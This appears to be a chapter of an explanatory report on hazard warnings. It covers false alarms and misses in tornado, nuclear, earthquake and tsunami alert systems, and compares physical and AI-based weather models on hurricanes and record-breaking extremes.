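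How an agency handles false alarms may matter as much as how many it issues. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for warning agencies, Mackie distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones and concludes that people who understand why an alarm was false usually respond as readily to the next one. The evidence as a whole supports a modest cry-wolf effect in some places, but not the assumption that each false alarm reduces public trust by a fixed amount.

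### The American tornado record

The US National Weather Service changed its threshold around 2012, which makes its tornado warnings a rare test of the trade between false alarms and misses. Brooks and Correia sorted the tornadoes of 31 years by whether a warning came before the tornado formed, while it was on the ground, or never:

| Year | Warned in advance | Warned during the tornado | Never warned |
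|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 2002 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

Between 1986 and 2011, the hit rate for tornado warnings rose from about a quarter to more than two-thirds, helped by a new network of radars in the 1990s. The lead time of successful warnings did not improve, averaging 18.8 minutes over the period. The official average rose only because the agency counted an unwarned tornado as having a lead time of zero, so warning of more tornadoes raised the average even though the warnings came no earlier.

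In May 2011 a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri, and official inquiries called for fewer false alarms. From 2012 forecasters issued warnings less readily and made them shorter, typically 30 minutes instead of 45. The hit rate and false alarm ratio both fell, and the average lead time dropped to 15.6 minutes. Brooks and Correia plotted each year on a ROC diagram and found that the later years lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, nearer the bottom left. The forecasters were as skilled as before but wanted more evidence before issuing a warning. Brooks and Correia had to assume how many harmless storms forecasters had considered, but other plausible values would not change the pattern.

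At the level of skill forecasters had reached, cutting the false alarm ratio by one percentage point lowered the hit rate by about two. Averaged by year, the share of tornadoes warned in advance fell from 66 per cent in 2008–2011 to 53 per cent in 2012–2016. In Paté-Cornell's terms, compliance would have had to rise by about a quarter to offset this. The false alarm ratio probably fell by about six points. Even on Trainor and colleagues' larger estimate, for sheltering, that would raise compliance only from 50 per cent to about 57, which is not enough. If only a fifth of people had sheltered before, the gain would roughly cancel the loss, but on Lim and colleagues' evidence there would be no gain.

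This rough calculation gives every tornado equal weight. The hit rate fell most for the weakest tornadoes, which seldom kill, so the change probably caused fewer deaths than the totals suggest. Kevin Simmons defended the emphasis on reducing false alarms in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, citing the higher death toll where false alarms are common. Yet his 2009 study with Sutter found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties about equally. It concluded that the agency could not save lives by trading one kind of error for the other, which means better forecasts would help more than a different threshold.

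The agency's later record shows the same priorities. Its targets are a hit rate of at least 72 per cent, a lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of no more than 71 per cent. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, found that the agency met the false alarm target in nine of the 12 years they reviewed, starting with fiscal year 2011, and consistently missed the other two targets. The agency now averages its official hit rate and lead time over every minute a tornado is on the ground, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures. It issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to Graham (2026). If 71 per cent of them were false alarms, the most the target allows, that would be about 2,140.

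### When a false alarm could be the disaster

On 13 January 2018 an emergency message wrongly told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way. Mackie cites research that found lingering symptoms of traumatic stress among those who received it. A false alarm in a government's nuclear warning system could do far more harm, because a leader who believed it might launch missiles in reply. In the cost-loss rule, C would then be about as large as L, so the threshold for launching would be close to certainty. If launching would prevent little of the damage, the rule would be never to launch. But missiles take about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and less from a nearby submarine, which leaves little time to become certain.

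On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other US command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected a launch, and called off the alert within minutes.

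On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused the next alarm. The headquarters constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers on the screens kept changing and differed between command posts. The sensors again showed no missiles. The fault recurred three days later.

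The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began when a new satellite system registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the heat of rocket engines. The system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He later explained that he distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars showed no missiles, but they could not have detected any until minutes later, when the missiles would have risen above the horizon.

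Petrov's judgement was right, but part of his reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the screens showed the kind of massive attack he expected in a real war. Checking a second source of evidence is more dependable than relying on an officer's sense of what an attack should look like, but the check is less useful if the same fault can affect both sources.

Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 100 and each detect 95 per cent of real attacks. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10,000 days. Requiring an alarm from both lowers the share of attacks detected to about 90 per cent. Now suppose that one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that affects both. They will then give false alarms together on about 11 days in 10,000. An alarm from the first sensor multiplies the odds of a real attack by 95.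 An alarm from an independent second sensor would multiply them by 95 again, but with the shared cause it multiplies them only by about nine. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still set off all three on one day in 1,000.

The 1979 and 1980 false alarms arose in the computers between the sensors and the screens. More sensors feeding the same computers would have made no difference, and officers discovered the errors by bypassing the computers and asking the stations directly. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused the false alarm, and radar was the useful check because sunlight on clouds does not affect it. For this reason, the United States looks for confirmation from both infrared satellites and ground radar, but waiting for the second sensor uses up minutes of an already short lead time.

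### Graded alerts

An agency that serves people with different cost-loss ratios can issue several levels of alert. If checking the news costs 0.2 on the shopkeeper's scale, it is worth doing at a 1 per cent chance of a flood, while the factory should still stay open until the chance reaches 40 per cent. US forecasters issue a tornado watch across many counties so that people can get ready, a warning when those in the path of a particular storm should take shelter, and a tornado emergency only in the most severe cases. Swiss avalanche forecasters use a five-level scale, and local officers combine the level with what they see on the ground before they close a road.

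The first level can also go only to experts. Above Preonzo in Switzerland, instruments measured how fast a rock face was moving and, when it passed a set speed, alerted specialists, who decided whether to evacuate the factories below. Sättele and colleagues describe how the specialists ordered evacuations before about 300,000 cubic metres of rock came down in May 2012. A false alarm at the first level meant some hours of work for a few people, so the threshold could be low. This arrangement needs lead time. Preonzo had days, but earthquake alerts leave only seconds. In the Illgraben, a Swiss valley, debris flows arrive five to 15 minutes after detection, so sensors switch on the sirens and red lights automatically.

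A warning system with graded levels still needs thresholds, because someone must decide where each level begins. Residents may also learn to wait for the highest level before acting. In a nuclear crisis, the intermediate steps can themselves be dangerous. When bomber crews started their engines as a precaution in June 1980, an adversary who detected it could have thought they were preparing to attack.

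## How do earthquake and tsunami warnings work once the event has begun?

An earthquake warning has to go out within seconds, before a scientist could look at the data, so a computer issues it without human review. By contrast, officers found that the nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false by contacting the sensor stations, which took minutes. Mexico has run an automatic earthquake warning system since 1991 and Japan since 2007. The US Geological Survey operates ShakeAlert, which covers California, Oregon and Washington.

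### From the first wave to the alert

An earthquake starts at one point on a fault, and the break, or rupture, spreads from there. The rupture sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. P waves travel at about 6 km per second and usually do little damage. S waves travel at about 3.5 km per second and normally bring the strong shaking.

Seismometers near the source detect the P wave first. A computer uses the wave's arrival times at several stations to locate where the earthquake began, and estimates the magnitude from the first seconds of shaking. It then predicts how hard the ground will shake at each place from the magnitude and the distance, using a formula that seismologists have fitted to records of past earthquakes. Wherever the predicted shaking exceeds the alarm threshold, the system sends an alert, which travels far faster than the seismic waves.

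Suppose the nearest seismometers are 18 km from the point where the rupture begins. The P wave reaches them after three seconds. If the computer needs five more seconds to collect data, predict the shaking and send the message, the alert arrives eight seconds after onset. The lead time in seconds at a distance of d km is then

d ÷ 3.5 − 8

At 100 km the S wave arrives after 28.6 seconds, so a user has about 20 seconds to take cover. At 50 km the user has six seconds. Anyone within 28 km gets no warning, because the S wave arrives before the alert. Seismologists call this area the blind zone, and it includes the places where the shaking is usually strongest. For someone who needs three seconds to get under a table, the blind zone in effect extends to about 38 km.

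Cutting the delay from eight seconds to five would shrink the blind zone's area by about 60 per cent. The delay is often longer. When a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck Nevada in December 2024, the first message went out after 16.3 seconds, according to ShakeAlert (2024). By then the S wave would have travelled about 57 km, nearly as far as Carson City, which is 63 km from the epicentre.

A seismometer in the user's own building avoids the delay of a network, but 100 km from the source it would not detect the P wave until 16.7 seconds after the earthquake began, leaving at most 12 seconds of warning. On-site sensors are more useful close to the source, where a network's message may arrive too late.

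### Why waiting improves the estimate

A system that sends its alert after eight seconds may not yet be able to estimate the earthquake's final size, because a large earthquake takes time to grow. A magnitude 5 rupture lasts about one second, and a magnitude 6.7 rupture about eight. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, cite evidence that small and large ruptures begin in the same way, so the first seconds do not reveal the final size. *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude* supports this for earthquakes above magnitude 7.5, which looked alike in their first three to five seconds. An earlier analysis that suggested otherwise used far fewer earthquakes.

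Minson and colleagues calculated the earliest warning that an ideal system could give. Their ideal system has no delays and tracks the rupture's growth perfectly. They assumed that it could estimate the final magnitude halfway through the rupture, because the release of energy tends to rise and fall symmetrically. They measured shaking as a percentage of the acceleration of gravity, g, with light shaking at about 2%g and very strong shaking at about 20%g.

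An earthquake must reach about magnitude 6.7 to cause shaking of 2%g at a distance of 100 km. The ideal system could recognise such an earthquake after four seconds, about 25 seconds before the S wave arrives. Shaking of 10%g at 65 km takes a magnitude 8 earthquake. The system would need about 18 seconds to recognise one, and the S wave would arrive at almost the same moment.

A long rupture can give more warning because the break takes time to travel along the fault. In one of the study's scenarios, a magnitude 8 earthquake begins off northern California and runs south towards San Francisco. After 20 seconds it has reached magnitude 7, and the predicted shaking in the city is only 2%g. Residents who accept an alert at that level get 48 seconds of warning, while those who want one only for shaking of 20%g get eight. But the earlier alert is more likely to prove unnecessary, because a rupture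 at this stage is more likely to stop than to continue past the city.

### Why low thresholds catch more damaging earthquakes

Even an exact magnitude and location are not enough to predict precisely how hard the ground will shake at a given address, because shaking also depends on the soil, the path of the waves and the way the fault breaks. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) considers a hypothetical system that knows the complete rupture at once but still predicts shaking with the usual formula. Actual shaking varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of about a factor of two. If the formula predicts shaking of 10% of gravitational acceleration, the true value lies between 5% and 20% about two times in three.

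This variation causes many more misses than false alarms if the system alerts only when the predicted shaking reaches the level that does damage, because small earthquakes are so common. At a given distance, earthquakes one magnitude unit smaller shake the ground about half as hard but are ten times as common. Each has about a 16 per cent chance of shaking the ground at least twice as hard as predicted. So for every earthquake predicted to just reach the damaging level, which has an even chance of doing so, there are ten smaller ones, and on average 1.6 of them reach that level without an alert.

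Minson and colleagues simulated 10 million earthquakes to find the best threshold for users with different costs. The table shows the results for a user who suffers damage above 20%g. The net saving is the share of the preventable loss that the user avoids, after paying for every response. In the terms of the cost-loss rule, it equals

hit rate × [1 − (C/L) ÷ (1 − false alarm ratio)]

| Alert when predicted shaking reaches | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Net saving if C/L is 1% | Net saving if C/L is 20% |
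|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6%g | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 20%g | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 8.2%g | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 6.4%g | about 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

Dropping to the floor and holding on to a table takes only a few seconds, so C/L is very small and a low threshold is best, even though about four in five alerts are false. The 20 per cent column applies to a hypothetical printing works in the study, which loses $200 if it stops its presses and $1,000 if they jam. The printing works also benefits from a threshold below the damage level, but at 6.4%g the cost of unnecessary stops cancels nearly all of the benefit. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning suits nuclear plants.

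These are results for an ideal system, and a real one also makes errors in estimating magnitude and location. For a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 km away, the predicted shaking can range from below 4%g to above 10%g if the magnitude estimate is off by half a unit in either direction. Newer methods predict shaking from the shaking already recorded nearby, without estimating a magnitude. Minson and colleagues think these methods could reduce the variation by about 20 per cent.

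A public system cannot set a separate alert threshold for every user, so Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, looked for the best common one using shaking maps of 143 earthquakes between magnitude 5.0 and 7.3. If ShakeAlert alerts only the places where it predicts shaking strong enough to need a warning, the alert area is too small even when its estimate of the earthquake is accurate. Lowering the threshold widens the area and reduces missed alerts. The best thresholds also gave the longest warnings, and most of the unnecessary alerts went to places where people would probably still feel some shaking.

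Saunders and colleagues call these alerts precautionary rather than false. That label is reasonable for people who felt the ground move and took cover, but less so for a factory that stopped production.

### Phones as seismometers

Many earthquake-prone countries have no dense network of seismometers. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses phones instead. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that the sensor that detects when someone turns a phone sideways can also detect a P wave if the phone is lying still. The phone sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which compares signals from many phones to confirm the earthquake and estimate its size. The system sends a "Be Aware" alert for light shaking and, for stronger shaking, a "Take Action" alert that fills the screen and makes a loud sound.

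Android phones detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years, according to *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025). Google sent alerts in 98 countries for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, about 60 a month. By March 2024 it had issued alerts for 1,279 events, and only three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third.

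Three false alerts in 1,279 is a very low ratio, but an alert counts as false here only if there was no earthquake at all. Minson and colleagues also count an alert as false for a person whose local shaking stays below the chosen level. In Google's user survey, 85 per cent of people who received an alert felt shaking. Only 36 per cent received it before the shaking began, while 28 per cent received it during the shaking and 23 per cent afterwards. People chose whether to answer, so these shares may not hold for everyone alerted.

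The count of false alerts also leaves out misses, including the worst failure of Google's system. On 6 February 2023 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Türkiye at 4:17 a.m., and another large one followed later that day. More than 55,000 people died. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's system estimated the first earthquake at magnitude 4.5 to 4.9. The earthquake actually released more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9. Google sent only 469 Take Action alerts for it, along with half a million quieter alerts that would not have woken people whose phones were set to Do Not Disturb. For the second earthquake it sent 8,158 Take Action alerts.

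The difficulty of estimating an earthquake's magnitude while the rupture is still growing cannot explain so large an error. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* describes a simulation that fed seismometer recordings of the same earthquakes to a conventional warning program. The program could have issued an alert four seconds into the first earthquake. Its early estimates of about magnitude 7 were still too low, but with low alert thresholds the program would have given up to 20 or 30 seconds of warning in areas of strong to severe shaking.

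Google's researchers blamed limitations in their detection algorithm and changed it. When they ran the first earthquake through the new version, it generated 10 million Take Action alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning. They had revised the algorithm in response to that same earthquake, so this was not an out-of-sample test.

On 23 April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck beneath the Sea of Marmara, about 75 km from Istanbul. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that Android's alert system detected it after 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. They put the share of true positives at 90 per cent and the share of alerts that were correct (precision) at 99 per cent. The median warning time was 56 seconds.

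That median applies to weak shaking. If the first alert went out about seven seconds after onset, a user with 56 seconds of warning was about 220 km from the source. According to Google's earlier account, people who felt moderate to strong shaking had between a few seconds and 20 seconds of warning. In Istanbul, the S wave would have arrived about 21 seconds after onset. The system widened its alert area at 14 seconds, so people there who got only the wider alert had about seven seconds of warning.

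The Marmara earthquake also did not test whether the system can follow an earthquake that keeps growing, which was the weakness that mattered in 2023. By Minson and colleagues' scaling, a magnitude 6.2 rupture lasts about four seconds, so this one had probably finished before the first alert. The system's ability to follow a much longer rupture has yet to be demonstrated in a live event.

People who receive alerts seem to care more about timing than about the estimate of magnitude. Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, used a language model to analyse 511 posts on the social network X about the Marmara alerts. Users tended to call an alert accurate if it came before the shaking and unhelpful if it came later. Only 78 posts made clear when the alert had arrived, and people who post about an alert are not a random sample. But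 Google's survey is consistent with this: 79 per cent of those who received an alert and felt nothing still found it very helpful. If that is typical, low alert thresholds may reduce trust less than the cry-wolf effect would suggest.

### An earthquake that did not happen

On 4 December 2025, just after 8 am, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. The message predicted moderate shaking in Carson City within about seven seconds (ShakeAlert, 2025), so nobody could have checked it before it went out.

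The system had relied on data from five seismometers. A preliminary analysis in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) found that three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data-processing centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. ShakeAlert's software for stopping signals like these from causing an alert proved inadequate.

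Signals from five stations seemed to confirm one another, but three of the stations shared a single fault, as in the false nuclear alarms. Waiting for another station with a separate data route would delay the alert. If that station were 20 km further from the source, the P wave would take another 3.3 seconds to reach it, and the radius of the blind zone would grow by almost 12 km. The USGS is instead trying to make the software better at recognising false signals without slowing the alerts.

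### Tsunamis allow more time, but not everywhere

An earthquake under the sea can lift or drop the sea floor and set off a tsunami. In open water its speed depends on the depth:

speed = √(9.8 × depth in metres) metres per second

In an ocean 4,000 m deep, a tsunami travels at about 200 metres per second, or 710 km per hour. Seismic waves travel many times faster, so a warning centre can issue a first message based on the earthquake alone and correct it when instruments at sea measure the tsunami.

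A short delay in issuing a warning matters little on a distant coast. The Galápagos are roughly 11,000 km from Kamchatka, so a tsunami moving at that speed takes about 16 hours to reach them. The first messages in July 2025 took ten minutes, about one per cent of that time. Near the source, the same ten minutes can be most of the time available, since a tsunami that starts 100 km offshore, in water averaging 1,000 m deep, arrives in about 17 minutes.

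Warning centres have to warn the nearest coast using an early estimate of magnitude, which may be far too low. During the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, the estimate from Japan's earthquake early-warning system levelled off near magnitude 8. Minson and colleagues explain that more time would not have corrected this, because the system used a limited band of frequencies. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as a magnitude 8. Japan's first tsunami forecast that day also used too low a magnitude and predicted waves that were too small. The Japan Meteorological Agency raised the forecast as more data came in, but by then the people nearest the source had less time to act on it. An agency can guard against this by deliberately making its first forecast high and lowering it later, but some people will then evacuate for waves that never come.

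## How are dangerous storms and floods forecast days ahead?

Forecasters can warn of a hurricane or a river flood days ahead because the weather that causes it develops slowly enough to calculate in advance. Their main method, numerical weather prediction, uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its present state.

### Calculating the weather step by step

A numerical model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. Equations for the motion of air, and for the conservation of mass, energy and water, give the rate at which these values change. The computer calculates how the values will change over the next few minutes, updates every cell, and repeats these steps until the forecast extends ten days or more ahead.

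Suppose the cells are 10 km wide, the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, and the cell to the west is 1°C colder. In a ten-minute step the air moves 6 km, so the temperature changes by about

−10 × 600 × (1 ÷ 10,000) = −0.6°C

A real model adds the effects of sunlight, evaporation, rising air and much else. The time step has to be short enough that air doesn't cross a whole cell in one step. Halving the width of the cells therefore requires four times as many cells in each layer and twice as many steps, or eight times as much computing. Models can only approximate anything smaller than a cell, including most thunderstorms. Tornadoes are smaller still, which is one reason tornado warnings come minutes ahead instead of days.

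The calculation also needs a starting value in every cell, and weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave many gaps. Forecasters fill them by data assimilation, which blends new observations with the model's previous forecast for the same moment. The more accurate of the two gets more weight. If the forecast for a cell is 20°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer reads 22°C with a typical error of 0.5°C, the best estimate is

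20 + [1² ÷ (1² + 0.5²)] × (22 − 20) = 21.6°C

If the two errors are independent, the typical error of the blend is 0.45°C, smaller than either. Meteorologists call the resulting picture of the whole atmosphere an analysis. They have also used a single modern model to produce analyses for past decades, called reanalyses. The most widely used, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

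### From small errors to a probability

In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated a run of a simple weather model, starting from numbers on a printout. The computer had calculated those numbers to six decimal places but printed only three. The new run followed the old one for a while and then produced completely different weather.

A one-line formula behaves the same way. It takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus that number, multiplies the result by four, and repeats with the new number. Sequences that start from 0.300 and 0.301 are still close after four steps, at 0.022 and 0.018. After eight steps they are at 0.45 and 0.72, and after ten at 0.04 and 0.62.

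Better observations delay this divergence but cannot prevent it. If errors double every two days, an error of 0.5°C becomes 8°C after eight days. Halving the initial error delays this by only two days.

Forecasters make an ensemble forecast by running the model many times from slightly different starting points, all consistent with the observations. ECMWF's ensemble has 50 such runs. A flood service can feed the predicted rainfall from each run into a river model. If the river overflows in 12 of the 50, the raw probability of a flood is 24 per cent.

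That figure still needs calibrating, because the runs usually differ too little from one another. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of ECMWF's ensemble for land temperatures in 2022 was only 65 to 70 per cent of the typical forecast error at short lead times, and about 88 per cent at five days.

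Suppose the 50 river levels follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.3 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the banks are at 5 metres. The chance of a flood is then 24 per cent. If past forecasts show that the standard deviation should be 1.43 metres, the chance rises to 31 per cent, and if the forecasts have also been 0.2 metres too low on average, it rises to 36 per cent. A farmer with a cost-loss ratio of 30 per cent would move the cattle away from the river at 36 per cent but not at 24 per cent.

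Fifty runs are also too few to capture rare outcomes reliably. An outcome with a 2 per cent chance in each run will be missing from all 50 about 36 per cent of the time. Running a physical model 1,000 times would solve this, but the computing would cost far too much for a daily forecast.

### Models that learn from past weather

A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on decades of analyses, usually ERA5. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere at one or two moments and estimates the state some hours later, typically six. Feeding the result back in extends the forecast to 10 or 15 days. Training takes a lot of computation, but a trained model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physical one, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Most learned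 models still need a starting point produced by data assimilation with a physical model.

The first successful learned models gave a single forecast, and many were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting an average. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35°C, which won't happen. The same averaging flattens the forecast peaks of storms and heatwaves.

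Newer models produce ensembles, and many of them train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a set of runs, this is the average distance between the runs and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two runs picked at random. Lower scores are better. Suppose the temperature could turn out to be either 30°C or 40°C. Two runs of 30°C and 40°C score 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 in either case, while two runs of 35°C score 5. The score therefore favours a model that represents both possibilities.

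WeatherNext Cyclones, from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is a model of this kind. Every run starts from the same analysis, and random changes to the network make the forecasts differ (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). The model is fast enough to produce 1,000 runs, so an outcome with a 2 per cent chance should appear in about 20 of them.

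### What hurricane forecasters found

Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are a good test because agencies score every forecast against what the storm did. The US National Hurricane Center first used learned models in live forecasting in 2025, after testing them with outside partners, according to the National Weather Service. The center's annual review, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, gives the average distance between the forecast and actual position of Atlantic storms that year. Converted to kilometres, the results are:

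| Lead time | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | ECMWF | US global model (GFS) | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 58 | 49 | 70 | 85 | 164 |
| 3 days | 151 | 123 | 190 | 238 | 544 |
| 5 days | 312 | 321 | 323 | 671 | 794 |

The baseline uses only the storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms. Human forecasters write the official forecast after comparing many models, and it is usually more accurate than any one of them. Google's model was more accurate for up to three days. At five days it was about as accurate as ECMWF's physical model in the Atlantic but clearly more accurate in the eastern Pacific, with an average error of 162 km against 252 km. The five-day figures come from only 59 and 49 forecasts, many of them for the same storms.

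In Google's own evaluation, which pools storms around the world from 2023 and 2024, the model had a larger advantage at five days, with an average error of 230 km against 370 km for the mean of ECMWF's ensemble. Alet and colleagues tested the model out of sample, retraining it for each test year on data up to the end of the previous year. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, that put Google's model first for 2026 storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote Google's evaluation, so these sources are not fully independent, although the hurricane center scores every model by the same published rules.

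Most of the progress had already come from physical models. Errors in predicting a storm's track one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 per cent over a couple of decades. In October 2025, Melissa was still a tropical storm four days before it struck Jamaica as a hurricane. The center was already predicting a major hurricane over the west of the island, with a position error of about 20 km, according to slides from its parent agency, NOAA.

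Intensity, the maximum wind speed, is harder to forecast than the track. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and a global model represents them well. The cyclone's strength depends on processes near the core that need a much finer grid, which agencies can run only over a limited region. In the Atlantic in 2025, the two-day wind speed forecasts from ECMWF's global model were off by 45 km/h on average, worse than the 42 km/h of a simple baseline. The best regional physical model had an average error of 29 km/h, the official forecast 24 km/h and Google's model 23 km/h. But in the eastern Pacific, the regional model did better than Google's at five days, with an error of 22 km/h against 31 km/h.

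Learned models have often made cyclones too weak because they are trained on analyses whose grid cells, about 28 km wide, smooth out the strongest winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, Google's general weather model, on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90 per cent of them, FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did, but it still tended to underestimate the peak winds. WeatherNext Cyclones reduces this problem by also training on a catalogue of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones that includes their actual wind speeds.

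The most dangerous cases are storms that strengthen by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) within a day, because people may go to bed expecting a weak storm and wake to a severe one. In the center's record for 2023 to 2025, its forecasters had a higher hit rate for this rapid intensification than the real-time models in the comparison, and a higher critical success index, which also accounts for false alarms. Unusual tracks can also be hard to forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an early learned model from China, predicted typhoon tracks better than physical models overall but worse when a storm made a rare sudden turn.

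### Storms missing from the training data

A physical model can simulate a storm stronger than any on record because the same equations apply to it, but a learned model is trained only on past weather. Sun and colleagues tested whether a learned model could predict how the strongest cyclones behave by learning from weaker ones. They used FourCastNet, which gives single forecasts, and the ERA5 record from 1979 to 2015.

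The researchers trained some copies of the model on the full record. For others, they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly every cyclone of Category 3 to 5. It took out a quarter of the data, so they trained a third set of copies on data with a random quarter removed but the strong cyclones kept. They then tested all the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

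The copies trained on strong cyclones forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak, but those trained without strong cyclones failed. As a storm approached the lowest pressures in their training data, the intensification they forecast slowed sharply. If a storm was already past that limit when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day in September 2023, but these copies predicted no more than a moderate Category 3 storm.

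The usual accuracy scores would not have exposed the problem. The deprived copies predicted everyday weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others did, so someone choosing a model by its average score would have had no reason to reject one that misses the worst hurricanes.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from FourCastNet's training data. Copies trained without those in the western Pacific could still forecast some there, evidently by learning from cyclones in the Atlantic and elsewhere. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as a model trained on the full record. Strong storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressures, but training on them did not help in this way because a different mechanism drives them. FourCastNet seems to need examples of the same physical process, which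 can come from another region.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied real record-breaking weather instead of removing data. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found every value in 2020 that exceeded the extremes of 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can produce thousands of records. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast.

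The learned models generally did better over the whole year, but the physical model did better on record-breaking weather at almost all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. They also tended to go wrong on the same events, so agreement among several learned models is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

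Wessel and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the comparison was unfair because all three learned models gave single forecasts. GraphCast was trained on squared error, which rewarded predicting the average of the possible outcomes, while Pangu-Weather and Fuxi were trained on absolute error, which rewarded predicting the median. Both the average and the median are milder than the extremes, whereas the physical forecast was one possible outcome, which can be extreme. The researchers therefore compared ECMWF's 50-run ensemble with ensembles from FGN and an operational version of Google's GenCast, on heat over land in 2022.

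For forecasts of record heat three days ahead, FGN's Brier score was 24 per cent better than ECMWF's physical ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21 per cent better. Correcting ECMWF's ensemble using its past errors improved its score by only 14 per cent. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every uncorrected ECMWF run, while 9 to 17 per cent were hotter than every FGN run. London's record on 19 July 2022 was hotter than all of ECMWF's runs for the city, even those made 12 hours ahead.

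This answers Zhang and colleagues' conclusion for ensemble heat forecasts, but not all of their evidence. They had also varied the threshold at which a forecast counted as predicting a record. A lower threshold would have compensated if the learned models had merely made every extreme milder by a similar amount, but GraphCast still identified records less accurately than the physical model.

The results also depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, on which Google's models had received extra training. Results against ERA5 were mixed, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Only 317,268 records for 2022 appear in both datasets, out of 622,799 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. The learned models again did better when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations,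 but by a smaller margin. Half of the station records were still above all of FGN's and GenCast's runs, and just over 60 per cent were above all of ECMWF's.

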